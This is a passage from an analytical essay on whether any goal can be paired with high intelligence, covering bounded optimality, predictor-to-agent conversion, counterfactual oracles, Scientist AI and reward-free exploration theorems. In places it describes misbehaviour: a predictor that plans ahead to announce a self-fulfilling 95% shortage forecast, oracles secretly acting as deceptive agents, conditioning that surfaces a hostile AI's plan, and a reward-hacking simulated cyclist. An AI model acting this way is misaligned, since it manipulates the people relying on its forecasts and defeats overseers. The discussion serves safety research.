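Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee that the best program for a goal will care about that goal, because Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's measure of success, which the program itself need not contain. On a small machine, the best program for growing trees might be one whose endless curiosity about soil makes it good at planting. By Armstrong's definition, this program has the goal of growing trees. Someone who thinks having a final goal means caring about it would say the program only wants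 to study soil.

Russell and Subramanian also have a looser standard, which ignores constant factors in speed. A program meets it if, when run on a machine *k* times as fast, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. This suggests a way to quantify the strong form. If agents that want clips need a *k* close to 1 to match the best clip makers of any kind, the goal adds almost nothing to the computing speed they need. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program of this type unless *k* were enormous. For AIXItl to match rivals of 1,000 bits, *k* would have to be about 10^301, even if someone else had already checked the proofs.

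They do prove that a single program can work for a whole family of objectives if its machine is made only four times as fast. The program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in turn, and keeps the best result. If the true deadline is 5 seconds, the 8-second program is good enough, and running the first four programs takes at most 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast does 20 seconds' work before the deadline, so it finishes in time. But these objectives differ only in how urgent the decision is, not in which actions are better, so the result doesn't cover a change from clips to trees.

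### Why would shrinking work for only one goal?

Yudkowsky's reply to critics starts from the formal designs for self-reflective agents, which accept any utility function. According to Arbital, the most advanced of these in early 2017 needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. A doubly exponential quantity such as 2^(2^n) grows from about four billion when *n* is 5 to about 10^308 when *n* is 10, so nobody could run such an agent on a hard problem.

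Yudkowsky argues that a critic who says every realistic AI will end up valuing all sapient life must also believe that the algorithm can be made faster when it computes which policies protect sapient life, but not when it computes which policies lead to the most paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect this difference. He adds that researchers are still finding more efficient designs, so the critic may have to keep narrowing the claim.

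The reply is strong against that critic, but weaker as an argument that efficient agents can have any goal. Two objectives that take equally long to achieve by exhaustive search often take very different amounts of time with faster methods. Given twenty items, a program could try all 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders and return the one that scores highest. This would take about as long whether the goal was to put twenty numbers in ascending order or to find the shortest route through twenty cities. The numbers can be sorted in fewer than a hundred comparisons, but nobody knows an exact method for finding the shortest route that is sure to stay fast as the number of cities grows.

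Yudkowsky could correctly point out that finding routes is just as hard for someone paid to do it, so the strong form already allows for this. The example shows only that we can't infer from a slow algorithm's neutrality that its fast versions will be neutral too. A slow design that checks everything would accept any objective whether or not the strong form was true, so its existence is little evidence either way. Faster designs that still accepted any objective would be better evidence.

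A critic also doesn't have to claim that kindness is the only goal still possible when computing is limited. Christiano, for instance, suggested that efficient agents might be better suited to goals about their own sensory data, which would exclude both paperclips and kindness. Someone who is undecided doesn't have to give Yudkowsky any explanation. The strong form covers every tractable goal, and we need some reason to believe it beyond the lack of a known exception.

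### Agents that people could build

Even if an excellent paperclip program of eight megabytes or less exists, people may have no way to find it. Armstrong says his results don't prove the thesis for agents we could build. He defends a weaker claim about those agents, that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on their final goals.

Armstrong starts with AIs of human ability. If people could copy a brain into a computer, they could build an AI with any goal that some human has had, from those of saints to those of serial killers. They could then push the copies further by rewarding more extreme behaviour. Armstrong suggests taking a charity worker obsessed with saving strangers' lives and redirecting the obsession to paperclips, though he calls this speculative. Builders could also make an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent, or alter a program at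 random and then restore its lost intelligence, though he admits that the restoration would probably undo part of the change in goals. These methods would produce a great variety of minds, but most of the methods start from a human mind, so they are weak evidence about goals far from anything human.

Armstrong distinguishes two views that oppose the orthogonality thesis for AIs more capable than people. "Convergence" is the view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" is the view that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have.

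His case against convergence is good. For the convergence claim to be true, AIs' goals would have to converge even when builders wanted some other goal and tried to prevent it. Showing that builders will fail to give AIs the goals they intend doesn't establish convergence, because accidents and bad programming might make the goals more varied.

Incompleteness would be enough to make the thesis false for AIs that people could build, and Armstrong concedes that his argument works less well against it. His second list of what deniers must accept includes the claims that a superintelligence can always trick its overseers, that no method could ever control it, and that nobody could build an AI that only answers questions. A believer in convergence may have to accept these claims, but someone who thinks that just one category of goals is out of reach doesn't. They could hold that overseers would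 manage to keep a superintelligence making paperclips but would fail if they ordered it to torture people.

The complaint that Armstrong refutes only an extreme opponent is therefore fair if we are discussing the AIs people will build. Suppose only two methods worked: copying the brains of capable people, and evolving programs by making them compete. Most superintelligences would then have goals like ours or goals that help an agent compete. A few exceptions would be enough to make convergence false, and the best paperclip program would still be possible even if no one ever found it.

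## Turning a predictor into an agent

Another of Armstrong's arguments starts with a predictor, also called an oracle, which answers questions about what will or would happen but doesn't act. This avoids the search for a good paperclip program. Armstrong imagines connecting a superintelligent predictor to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI uses the predictor to find out what each of its options would lead to and takes the one that best achieves G, so the pair forms a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong concludes that if no such agent is possible, nobody could build the predictor either.

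The combined agent runs a short loop:

1. List some plans.
2. For each plan *p*, ask the predictor what would happen if the agent carried out *p*.
3. Score each predicted outcome with the objective U.
4. Carry out the plan with the highest score.
5. Tell the predictor what happened, and return to step 1.

Armstrong adds that every superintelligent agent has to predict the results of its actions, whatever its goal. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that agents with certain goals can predict very well, but that nobody could use the same skill for any other goal.

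The argument is convincing if computing power is unlimited, because the AI could then list every possible plan and the predictor could be perfect. On a physical machine, steps 1, 2 and 4 are harder than they look.

### Finding plans worth asking about

Suppose one random plan in a billion works. An agent that asks a predictor about random plans, one at a time, will need about a billion questions on average to find a plan that works, which takes about 12 days at a thousand questions a second. A plan would have these odds if it consisted of nine decisions, each with ten options of which only one is right. With three more such decisions, the search would take about 32 years.

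A very precise predictor could shorten the search. The agent could ask for its chance of success if it made the first decision in a certain way and all the others at random. The right choice raises the chance from one in a billion to one in 100 million, and a wrong choice lowers it to zero. The agent could settle all nine decisions this way with at most 90 questions. But if the predictor's probabilities are off by as little as one in a million, the agent won't notice the difference and will need some other source of good plans.

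In Armstrong's argument, the human-level AI supplies the plans. If it lists only plans that a person could think of, the combined agent will be superb at choosing among human ideas but may never find a better one. To get better plans, it could ask the predictor what a cleverer designer would propose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI and warns that a user could turn it into an agent in much this way, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. Even if no capable mind wants paperclips, and the predictor therefore has no such mind to predict, it could predict what a team of engineers would do if someone paid them to make paperclips.

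In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking a predictor for a better plan makes an unsafe output more likely, because the user has to ask it to assume something less likely. For instance, suppose the predictor thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hostile AI wrote a certain document, and that such an AI would always write a plan as good as the one the user wants. If one human author in ten could do the same, asking for such a plan raises the chance that the author is a hostile AI to about 1%. If only one in a million could, the chance rises to 99.9%. The plan might then serve the imagined AI's goals instead of the user's.

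This shows that the system that lists the plans can introduce goals of its own. The same thing could happen with any goal that requires a plan much better than people usually write, so it doesn't show that some goals can't be given to a planner.

### What would happen if

Step 2 requires predicting what would happen if the agent carried out a plan. Records show what happened when people chose to carry it out, and those outcomes can be very different. Suppose a paperclip factory has a backup generator, and one day in five is stormy. On calm days the factory makes 100 boxes of clips with or without the generator. On stormy days it makes 60 boxes with the generator running and 20 without it. The staff run the generator on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones.

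| Average boxes per day | Generator running | Generator off |
|---|---|---|
| In the factory's records | 72 | 98 |
| If the agent made this choice every day | 92 | 84 |

The generator looks harmful in the records because the staff mostly run it during storms. An agent that relied on the records would leave it off and make 84 boxes a day when it could have made 92.

Statisticians write P(*o* | *a*) for the probability of outcome *o* in cases where *a* happens, and P(*o* | do(*a*)) for its probability if someone makes *a* happen regardless of the circumstances. The agent needs the second probability, and it can't estimate that from more records of the same kind unless they include the weather. A tree agent would make the same mistake about a generator that powered its irrigation pumps.

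This problem may be worse for unusual goals, though. Many people have run generators, but nobody has tried to turn a mountain range into paperclips, so the predictor would have to work out the consequences of that plan from general theories, with no records of similar attempts to correct it.

### Picking the biggest mistake

Step 4 picks the plan with the highest score, which may be the one the predictor overrates most. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 equally good plans, and the predictor's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the winning plan will look about 3.2 units better than it is. This overestimate grows with the number of plans considered, from 1.5 units with ten plans to 4.9 with a million.

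The agent loses nothing here, because all the plans are equally good. But suppose it also considers a familiar plan that is actually one unit better than the others, and the predictor estimates its value exactly. At least one of the other 1,000 plans will almost certainly have a higher estimate, so the agent won't choose the best plan.

Choosing the plan with the highest score can still be worthwhile. If the true values of the 1,000 plans also have a standard deviation of one unit, the chosen plan's score will be about 4.6 units above average, and its true value will be about 2.3 units above average.

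Bengio and colleagues warn that if a model is overconfident, a search for good policies may turn up "false treasures", policies that are good only in the model. They propose averaging over all plausible theories, weighted by how well each explains the data and how simple it is. A predictor that did this perfectly would allow for its own uncertainty about the 1,000 plans and rate them all below the familiar one. But the calculation is too long to do exactly, so they would train neural networks to approximate it, and some false treasures may remain.

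Whether these errors favour some goals depends on what the predictor is good at predicting. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that any real oracle has limited resources, so designing one means making trade-offs about which users it will serve. If a predictor had learned mostly about forestry, a tree agent would do better with it than a clip agent would. This would count against the strong form of the thesis only if nobody could make an equally good predictor for clips with the same resources.

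### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can alter what it predicts. Suppose a town asks a predictor how likely a wire shortage is. If the predictor announces a risk of 50% or less, nobody hoards wire and the true risk is 10%. If it announces more than 50%, people hoard and the true risk is 95%. An announcement of either 10% or 95% would therefore be accurate.

Suppose also that the predictor's builders penalize it by the squared difference between its forecast and the result, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. Its average penalty is 0.09 if it announces 10% and 0.0475 if it announces 95%. A predictor that planned ahead to reduce its penalty would announce 95% and cause the shortage.

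*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual" oracle to avoid this. A device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is rewarded only for the accuracy of erased answers. Because it can't predict which answers the device will erase, it does best by always giving the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it. In the example, it announces 10%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so real users see every answer.

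Counterfactual oracles suit forecasts better than they suit step 2. If the device erases the predictions about every plan, the agent can't use them to choose one. The agent could instead choose a plan at random on those occasions, and the oracle could earn its reward by predicting the result. This would also solve the generator problem, because the agent's choice would no longer depend on the weather. But the oracle would learn only from these rare occasions, and a random plan might be disastrous.

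Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information the oracle can send. An oracle that can only pick one of 1,000 listed plans sends about ten bits, which is too little to persuade anyone of anything. But it could still pick the plan that best served some goal of its own.

### Can a predictor stay free of goals?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that the most useful AIs will remain tools that only answer questions. He argues that agents are worth more to their owners because a tool has to wait for someone to act on its answers. He also expects agents to learn better, because they can learn to choose well which data to collect and which calculations to run.

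Even if Branwen is right, Armstrong's argument may still hold. A predictor that plans its own research to predict accurately would be as useful to a clip agent as to a tree agent. The argument fails only if the predictor has goals that make it mislead people about some plans. A predictor that cared about trees might exaggerate the harm of cutting them down. Hubinger and colleagues include a predictor that is really a deceptive agent in their list of risks.

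Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor without such goals. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals, and its only actions would be to report probabilities. They define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to make the observed data as probable as possible therefore has no goal, while one that counts one class twice as heavily as another does.

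*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a formal argument. Before training, software rewrites most statements in the data as reports that somebody made them. The predictor then has to estimate whether each statement is true, instead of learning to repeat it. Training uses a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards or selects a version of the predictor for the effects of its published answers. In the wire example, nothing in training would push it towards announcing 95%.

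The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. If several answers would come true once published, separate code would choose among them by rules that people can inspect. If no answer would come true, the code could choose the one closest to what would happen after it was published.

That last rule can give bad results. Suppose people will repair a dam only if the announced risk of a flood is at least 50%. Repairing it would cut the risk to 5%, and otherwise the risk will stay at 80%. The announcement closest to the resulting risk is just under 50%, which leaves the dam broken. The design also withholds an answer if releasing it looks much more dangerous than staying silent, but this guardrail wouldn't help, because silence leaves the dam broken too. Deciding whether to issue a false warning that saves the town requires an objective, which the predictor isn't supposed to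 have.

The paper's main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated false answers, and they expect C to be small because training never rewards such coordination. The bound follows from the definitions, so the case for safety depends on these two expectations. The paper also gives requirements for the software that rewrites the data, but no finished algorithm.

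The guarantees cover goals that arise inside the predictor, and the paper says they don't prevent people from using it as part of an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that separate, inspectable code would carry out any actions the wider system needed. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and other software allows the patch only if the forecast risks are below set limits. If a programmer replaced this safety check with an instruction to pick the plan that yields the most paperclips, the result would be Armstrong's agent. Armstrong's argument therefore gets stronger as Bengio's team gets closer to building a predictor without goals.

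The project now has substantial funding. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the nonprofit behind it, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million and Germany announced €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

### Recovering a predictor from an agent

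Armstrong turns a predictor into an agent. Richens and colleagues do the reverse, with a theorem that shows how to get a predictor from a capable agent by watching its choices.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed world with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and never choose at random. It accepts goals of up to *n* sub-goals, and its failure rate on them, compared with the best policy, is at most δ.

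Suppose pressing a lever releases a paperclip with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this number from the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve either by turning left and then getting at most *k* clips from 100 presses, or by turning right and then getting more than *k*. If *k* is 50, a competent agent turns left, because it will probably get fewer than 50 clips. If *k* is 10, it turns right. The observer tries different values of *k*, finds that the agent switches at about 30, and estimates the probability as 30/100.

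If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 5 percentage points if the agent can handle 201 sub-goals, and about 2.6 points if it can handle 801. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a probability of 0.001 and 201 sub-goals, the error could be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned that a rare accident can happen.

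Agents that care only about the next step are an exception, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one may reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

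*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see the whole state. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between left and right would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The goals also have to refer to real states. If they referred only to the agent's observations, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

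Someone who recovered the probabilities could use them to plan for any objective, as some robots already do with learned world models. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only *n* simple either-or goals. An agent that had learned a few hundred simple tasks with levers could therefore contain the information needed to make paperclips or plant trees in the same world. This is evidence against the idea that knowledge gained while pursuing some goals is useless for others.

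The facts can be recovered from the agent's policy, but this doesn't show that the agent keeps its knowledge and its objective in separate parts. The policy may not use the facts in a form that a designer could remove and attach to another goal. The theorem also assumes an agent that will pursue whichever goal it receives. Someone who thinks that highly intelligent agents can have only certain goals could deny that a highly intelligent agent of this kind is possible. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that makes only paperclips and accepts no other goal.

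A recovered model also leaves most of the planning undone, and its errors can compound. If each of a plan's 20 steps works 90% of the time, the plan has a 12% chance of success. If the model puts each step at 95%, the plan appears to have a 36% chance. An agent that picks the plan with the highest score will tend to choose plans with overestimates like this.

The model may also not be enough to answer every question of the kind in step 2. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its own world without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Suppose the pressure in a boiler and the reading on its gauge always change together, and none of the agent's actions can move the needle without changing the pressure. The agent can do its job perfectly without knowing that the pressure moves the needle. If its owner later gives it a tool that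 can turn the needle by hand, the recovered model won't show whether the pressure would change too.

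## Theorems on whether one search serves every objective

An agent with a good world model still has to search for a plan, and some goals may take more search than others. The strong form of the thesis allows for this if a hired agent would have the same trouble. Most of the theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are worlds with a set of states where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The objective is a table of rewards, one for each state and action, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward.

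### A known world with few states

A robot starts in a hall. Going left takes it to a clip bench with probability 0.9, and going right takes it to a greenhouse with probability 0.6. If a move fails, the robot stays in the hall and can try again. Once it reaches either place, it remains there. The clip goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins at the bench, and the tree goal does the same for the greenhouse.

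Value iteration is a method that works backwards from the last step. Let V(*k*, *s*) be the most reward the robot can expect from state *s* with *k* steps left, and let V(0, *s*) be 0. Then

V(*k*, *s*) = max over *a* of [r(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*k* − 1, *s*′)]

where the sum covers every possible next state *s*′.

| Steps left | Value of the hall for clips | Value of the hall for trees |
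|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.44 |

With three steps left, for example, going left is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.89 clips. Each row takes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 multiplications, for three states, two actions and three possible next states, whatever the table of rewards. The tree agent expects less only because the greenhouse is harder to reach. A robot that valued clips but worked for a tree planter would make the same calculation as the tree agent and also expect 1.44.

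With S states and A actions, each pass takes about A × S² multiplications, as Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*. If the agent acts for a set number of steps, the number of passes is also set. An agent that goes on forever usually discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a factor β for every step of delay, and repeats the calculation until its choices settle, so the rewards can affect how many passes it needs.

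*The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) gives an example with three states. The agent can take a single payment now, or wait one step and then receive 1 in every step forever. With a discount factor β of 1/2, waiting is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. If the single payment is 0.999, value iteration needs 11 passes to identify waiting as the better choice. If the payment is a billionth less than 1, it needs 31. Moving the payment still closer to 1 increases the number of passes without limit, even though only the rewards change.

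This hardly matters in practice, because an agent that stops too early loses no more than the gap. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) bounds the computation needed to find a nearly optimal policy. The bound depends on the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the accuracy required, but not on which states have the rewards.

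A more patient agent has to look further ahead. If β is 0.5, a reward seven steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, whereas if β is 0.99, the reward has to be 459 steps away to count for that little. But a clip agent has to look no further ahead than an equally patient tree agent, so the strong form is very nearly true in small, known worlds.

### Exploring before the goal is known

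If the robot doesn't know the probabilities, it has to learn them by acting. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) ask how much an agent must explore if it will learn its goal only afterwards. Their agent acts in many episodes of H steps each.

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it pretends that being in that state at that step is the only thing with a reward, and learns policies that get it there.
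2. It follows these policies at random, trying different actions when it arrives, and records what happens.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from its records.
4. When someone gives it a table of rewards, it plans with the estimates and does no more exploring.

The agent can neglect states that it could hardly ever reach, because they can't add much to its total reward under any goal.

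Suppose an environment has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's expected total must come within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, Jin and colleagues prove that H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every possible reward table, and that no method can always succeed with fewer than H²S²A/ε². Learning for one known reward table takes about H²SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every goal takes at least S times as many.

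The factor of S comes from how sampling errors add up. Suppose an action leads to any of 100 states with equal probability, and an agent has tried it 10,000 times. If a goal chosen beforehand gives a reward of 1 in half of those states, the agent's estimate of the action's value will typically be off by about 0.004. But someone who saw the agent's records before choosing the goal could put the rewards in the states that had come up too often. The errors would then all raise the estimate, making it too high by about 0.04. To reduce this error to 0.004, the agent would need 100 times as many trials, a factor equal to the number of states.

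A survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls the factor of S "the price of reward generality". It explains the factor by noting that a state the agent neglected might be the only one with a reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because there are only S × H goals of that kind, one for each state and step, and an agent can prepare for so short a list with little extra exploration.

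### A million goals or all of them

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies an agent that has to prepare for N goals fixed before it explores. The paper's method needs about log N × H⁵SA/ε² episodes. The number of episodes grows with the logarithm of N because the chance of a misleading result falls exponentially as the agent collects more data. If a certain amount of data has a one in a thousand chance of being misleading about a given goal, three times as much has a chance of roughly one in a billion. With a million goals, the chance that the larger amount is misleading about any of them is then at most about one in a thousand.

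With 1,000 states, preparing for every goal multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 1,000, while preparing for a million fixed goals multiplies it by about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. The table extends the comparison to longer lists of goals. It leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors, so it shows how the number of episodes grows but doesn't predict the actual number.

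| Goals the agent must be ready for | Cost compared with one goal |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of a million | 14 |
| A fixed list of 10^100 | 230 |
| Every way of marking each state good or bad | 690 |
| Every table of rewards | 1,000 |

Later work has nearly closed the gaps between what these methods need and the minimum for any method. Ridel and Cohen's *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that preparing for every goal takes at least about H³S²A/ε² episodes in worlds whose transition probabilities can change from one step of an episode to the next. A method that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 needs about that many.

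For a fixed list whose length is polynomial in S, A and H, Ridel and Cohen's own method needs about H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes. If episodes last 10 steps and ε is 0.1, the second term alone is as large as the number of episodes needed to prepare for every goal, so the guarantee is no better than it would be without a list. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removes this term. Its agent has the list while it explores. For each goal, the agent keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well it can do, and it runs more episodes for goals where the two are far apart. All the goals share one table of transitions, so an episode run for trees also improves the plan for clips.

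Chen and Zhang also prove that, for long lists, no method can do much better than H³SA/ε² × min(log N, S). Log N equals S when N is e^S, which is about 10^434 goals for 1,000 states. Zhang and colleagues had proved that the logarithm is necessary when the agent must also estimate the rewards from samples. Chen and Zhang show that it is necessary even when the agent knows every reward from the start.

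The extra factor of S may also disappear in worlds with more structure. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) study worlds in which *d* known features describe each state and action, and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Preparing for every goal takes about *d*²H⁵/ε² episodes, and even a single goal can take *d*²H²/ε², so the dependence on *d* is the same. But "every goal" here includes only goals whose rewards are also linear in the features. If the features recorded the height and age of plants but nothing about metal, the theorem would cover many goals about trees but none about clips. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method of exploring first and planning later to a more flexible class of models.

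The extra factor of S doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is making paperclips, because it can learn for that goal alone. The worst-case bound for a single goal is the same whichever goal it is.

These results also bear on the worry that a clip agent would lose to a curious one. Zhang and colleagues' agent explores with all rewards set to zero, guided only by a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It then learns a single task about as fast, in the worst case, as the goal-directed method it is based on. Curiosity is therefore a good research strategy in these worlds, but a clip agent can use the same bonus to gather data and drop it once it has the data. This may not work as well for a scientist, who can't list all the states of the world.

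A worst-case bound can also hide differences between goals. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) considers agents that want the highest average reward per step. The number of samples they need in the hardest worlds grows with the span of the goal, which is the most reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state, even if it acts perfectly from then on. For example, suppose a corridor of 21 rooms has a bench for making clips at one end and a greenhouse for growing trees in the middle. One agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the bench, and another gets the same for each step in the greenhouse. From the worst start, the clip agent loses 20 steps of reward and the tree agent loses 10, so the bound for clips is twice as large. This difference comes from where the rooms are, so anyone paid to make clips there would face it too.

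### No free lunch

Some searches can't use a world model. They try a plan, get its score, and then choose another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all searches of this kind that never repeat a plan do equally well on average over every possible objective.

Suppose there are three plans, X, Y and Z, and an objective scores each 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objectives. One searcher tries X and then Y, while another tries Z and then Y.

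| X | Y | Z | Best score from X, Y | Best score from Z, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each searcher finds a score of 1 for six of the eight objectives. Using the first result to choose what to try next wouldn't help, because the first score carries no information about the others. Of the four objectives that give X a 1, two give Y a 1 and two give it a 0, and the same is true of the four that give X a 0.

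The theorem does not show that no search can be good at pursuing goals in general, because it gives equal weight to every objective and almost all objectives are patternless. If a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million plans and 2^1,048,576 ways to mark each plan good or bad. Fewer than 2^1,000 of these can be described in fewer than 1,000 bits. Most of the others amount to a list of a million coin tosses. With 300 choices, such a list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Armstrong already excludes goals too complex to store.

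Ordinary goals in our world have far more pattern than this. The colour of a delivery truck rarely affects how many clips a factory makes, and a plan that works on Monday will usually work on Tuesday. An agent with a world model can also do better than guess and check. In the robot's world, a few rewards determine the score of every policy, so value iteration can find the best policy without trying any of them.

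The theorem still implies that a shortcut that beats random search on some objectives must do worse on others. For instance, an agent might save time by trying only small variations on its best plan so far. This works well when similar plans have similar scores, but badly when small improvements lead away from the best possible plan. Efficient search therefore depends on assumptions about the objective.

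The theorem makes it risky to argue for the strong form from a single fast search procedure that accepts any goal. But a clip agent and a tree agent can use different shortcuts, and many useful assumptions about physics or engineering would help both. The theorem treats all objectives alike, so it gives no reason to think that good shortcuts exist for kindness but not for clips.

### Worlds too large to list

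Value iteration goes through every state, so it is practical only if there aren't too many. A world with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one with 100 has about 10^30. Planning programs therefore describe each action compactly, by listing the few conditions that must hold beforehand and the few facts that the action makes true or false.

Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether any plan in such a world reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every case of a PSPACE-complete problem. Bylander's result holds even if each action has at most two conditions and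 two effects.

This statement concerns the hardest cases, and goals in the same world can differ enormously in how many moves they require. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs. The player moves one disc at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, getting the smallest disc to the third peg takes one move, while getting the whole stack there takes 2^20 − 1, or about a million.

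A small change to a goal can also make planning much harder. If a robot has to arrange children's blocks into certain towers, it can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This takes at most 2*n* moves for *n* blocks, and the plan is easy to find. If the robot must also use as few moves as possible, nobody knows a method that always finds a plan quickly.

None of this contradicts the strong form, since a hired agent would have to move the same discs. Arbital's goal about the hash of the universe is an extreme case of the same kind. But these examples show that value iteration looked neutral because it does the full work even for easy goals, like the exhaustive search that took as long to sort numbers as to find a route. The 20-disc puzzle has about 3.5 billion arrangements, and value iteration would go through all of them on every pass, even for an agent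 that only had to move the smallest disc.

### The same best policy, but a longer search

Two objectives can even have the same optimal behaviour and still differ in how long it takes to find. For example, a lock might have two buttons and 20 stages. At each stage, one button moves the lock forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that wants to open the lock in as few presses as possible loses one point per press until the lock opens.

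An agent that presses buttons at random needs about 2.1 million presses on average to open the lock. It loses a point for every press, right or wrong, so its score doesn't show which buttons are better until the lock opens. Jin and colleagues also note that random walks can take exponentially long to reach a reward. Such methods are still common because they are simple and easy to scale up, according to *Leveraging Temporally Extended Behavior Sharing for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

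Under a different objective, the agent still loses a point per press, but it gains a point whenever the lock moves forward and loses a further *k* points when the lock resets from stage *k*. A correct press now scores 0 and a wrong one scores −1 or worse, so one press at each stage identifies the right button. Even if its first guess is wrong at every stage, the agent opens the lock within 230 presses.

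The best policy hasn't changed. Whatever detours the agent makes, the points it gains for moving forward and loses for resets add up to exactly 20 by the time the lock opens, so they can't make one successful policy better than another. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′

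F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. In the lock, γ is 1 and Φ is the number of stages passed. A bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. If a designer uses a bonus that can't be written this way, there is some world in which it does change them. Ng and his co-authors mention a simulated cyclist that received a reward for riding towards its destination and no penalty for riding away, and learned to go round in circles.

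The original lock agent is about 9,000 times slower than the one with the helpful bonus only because it searches badly. Its goal doesn't prevent it from using a better search, so the slowdown isn't a counterexample to the strong form. If the agent remembered which buttons it had tried at each stage and went back to try the others, it would also finish within 230 presses. If it knew how the lock worked, it could plan the whole sequence and open it in 20 presses.

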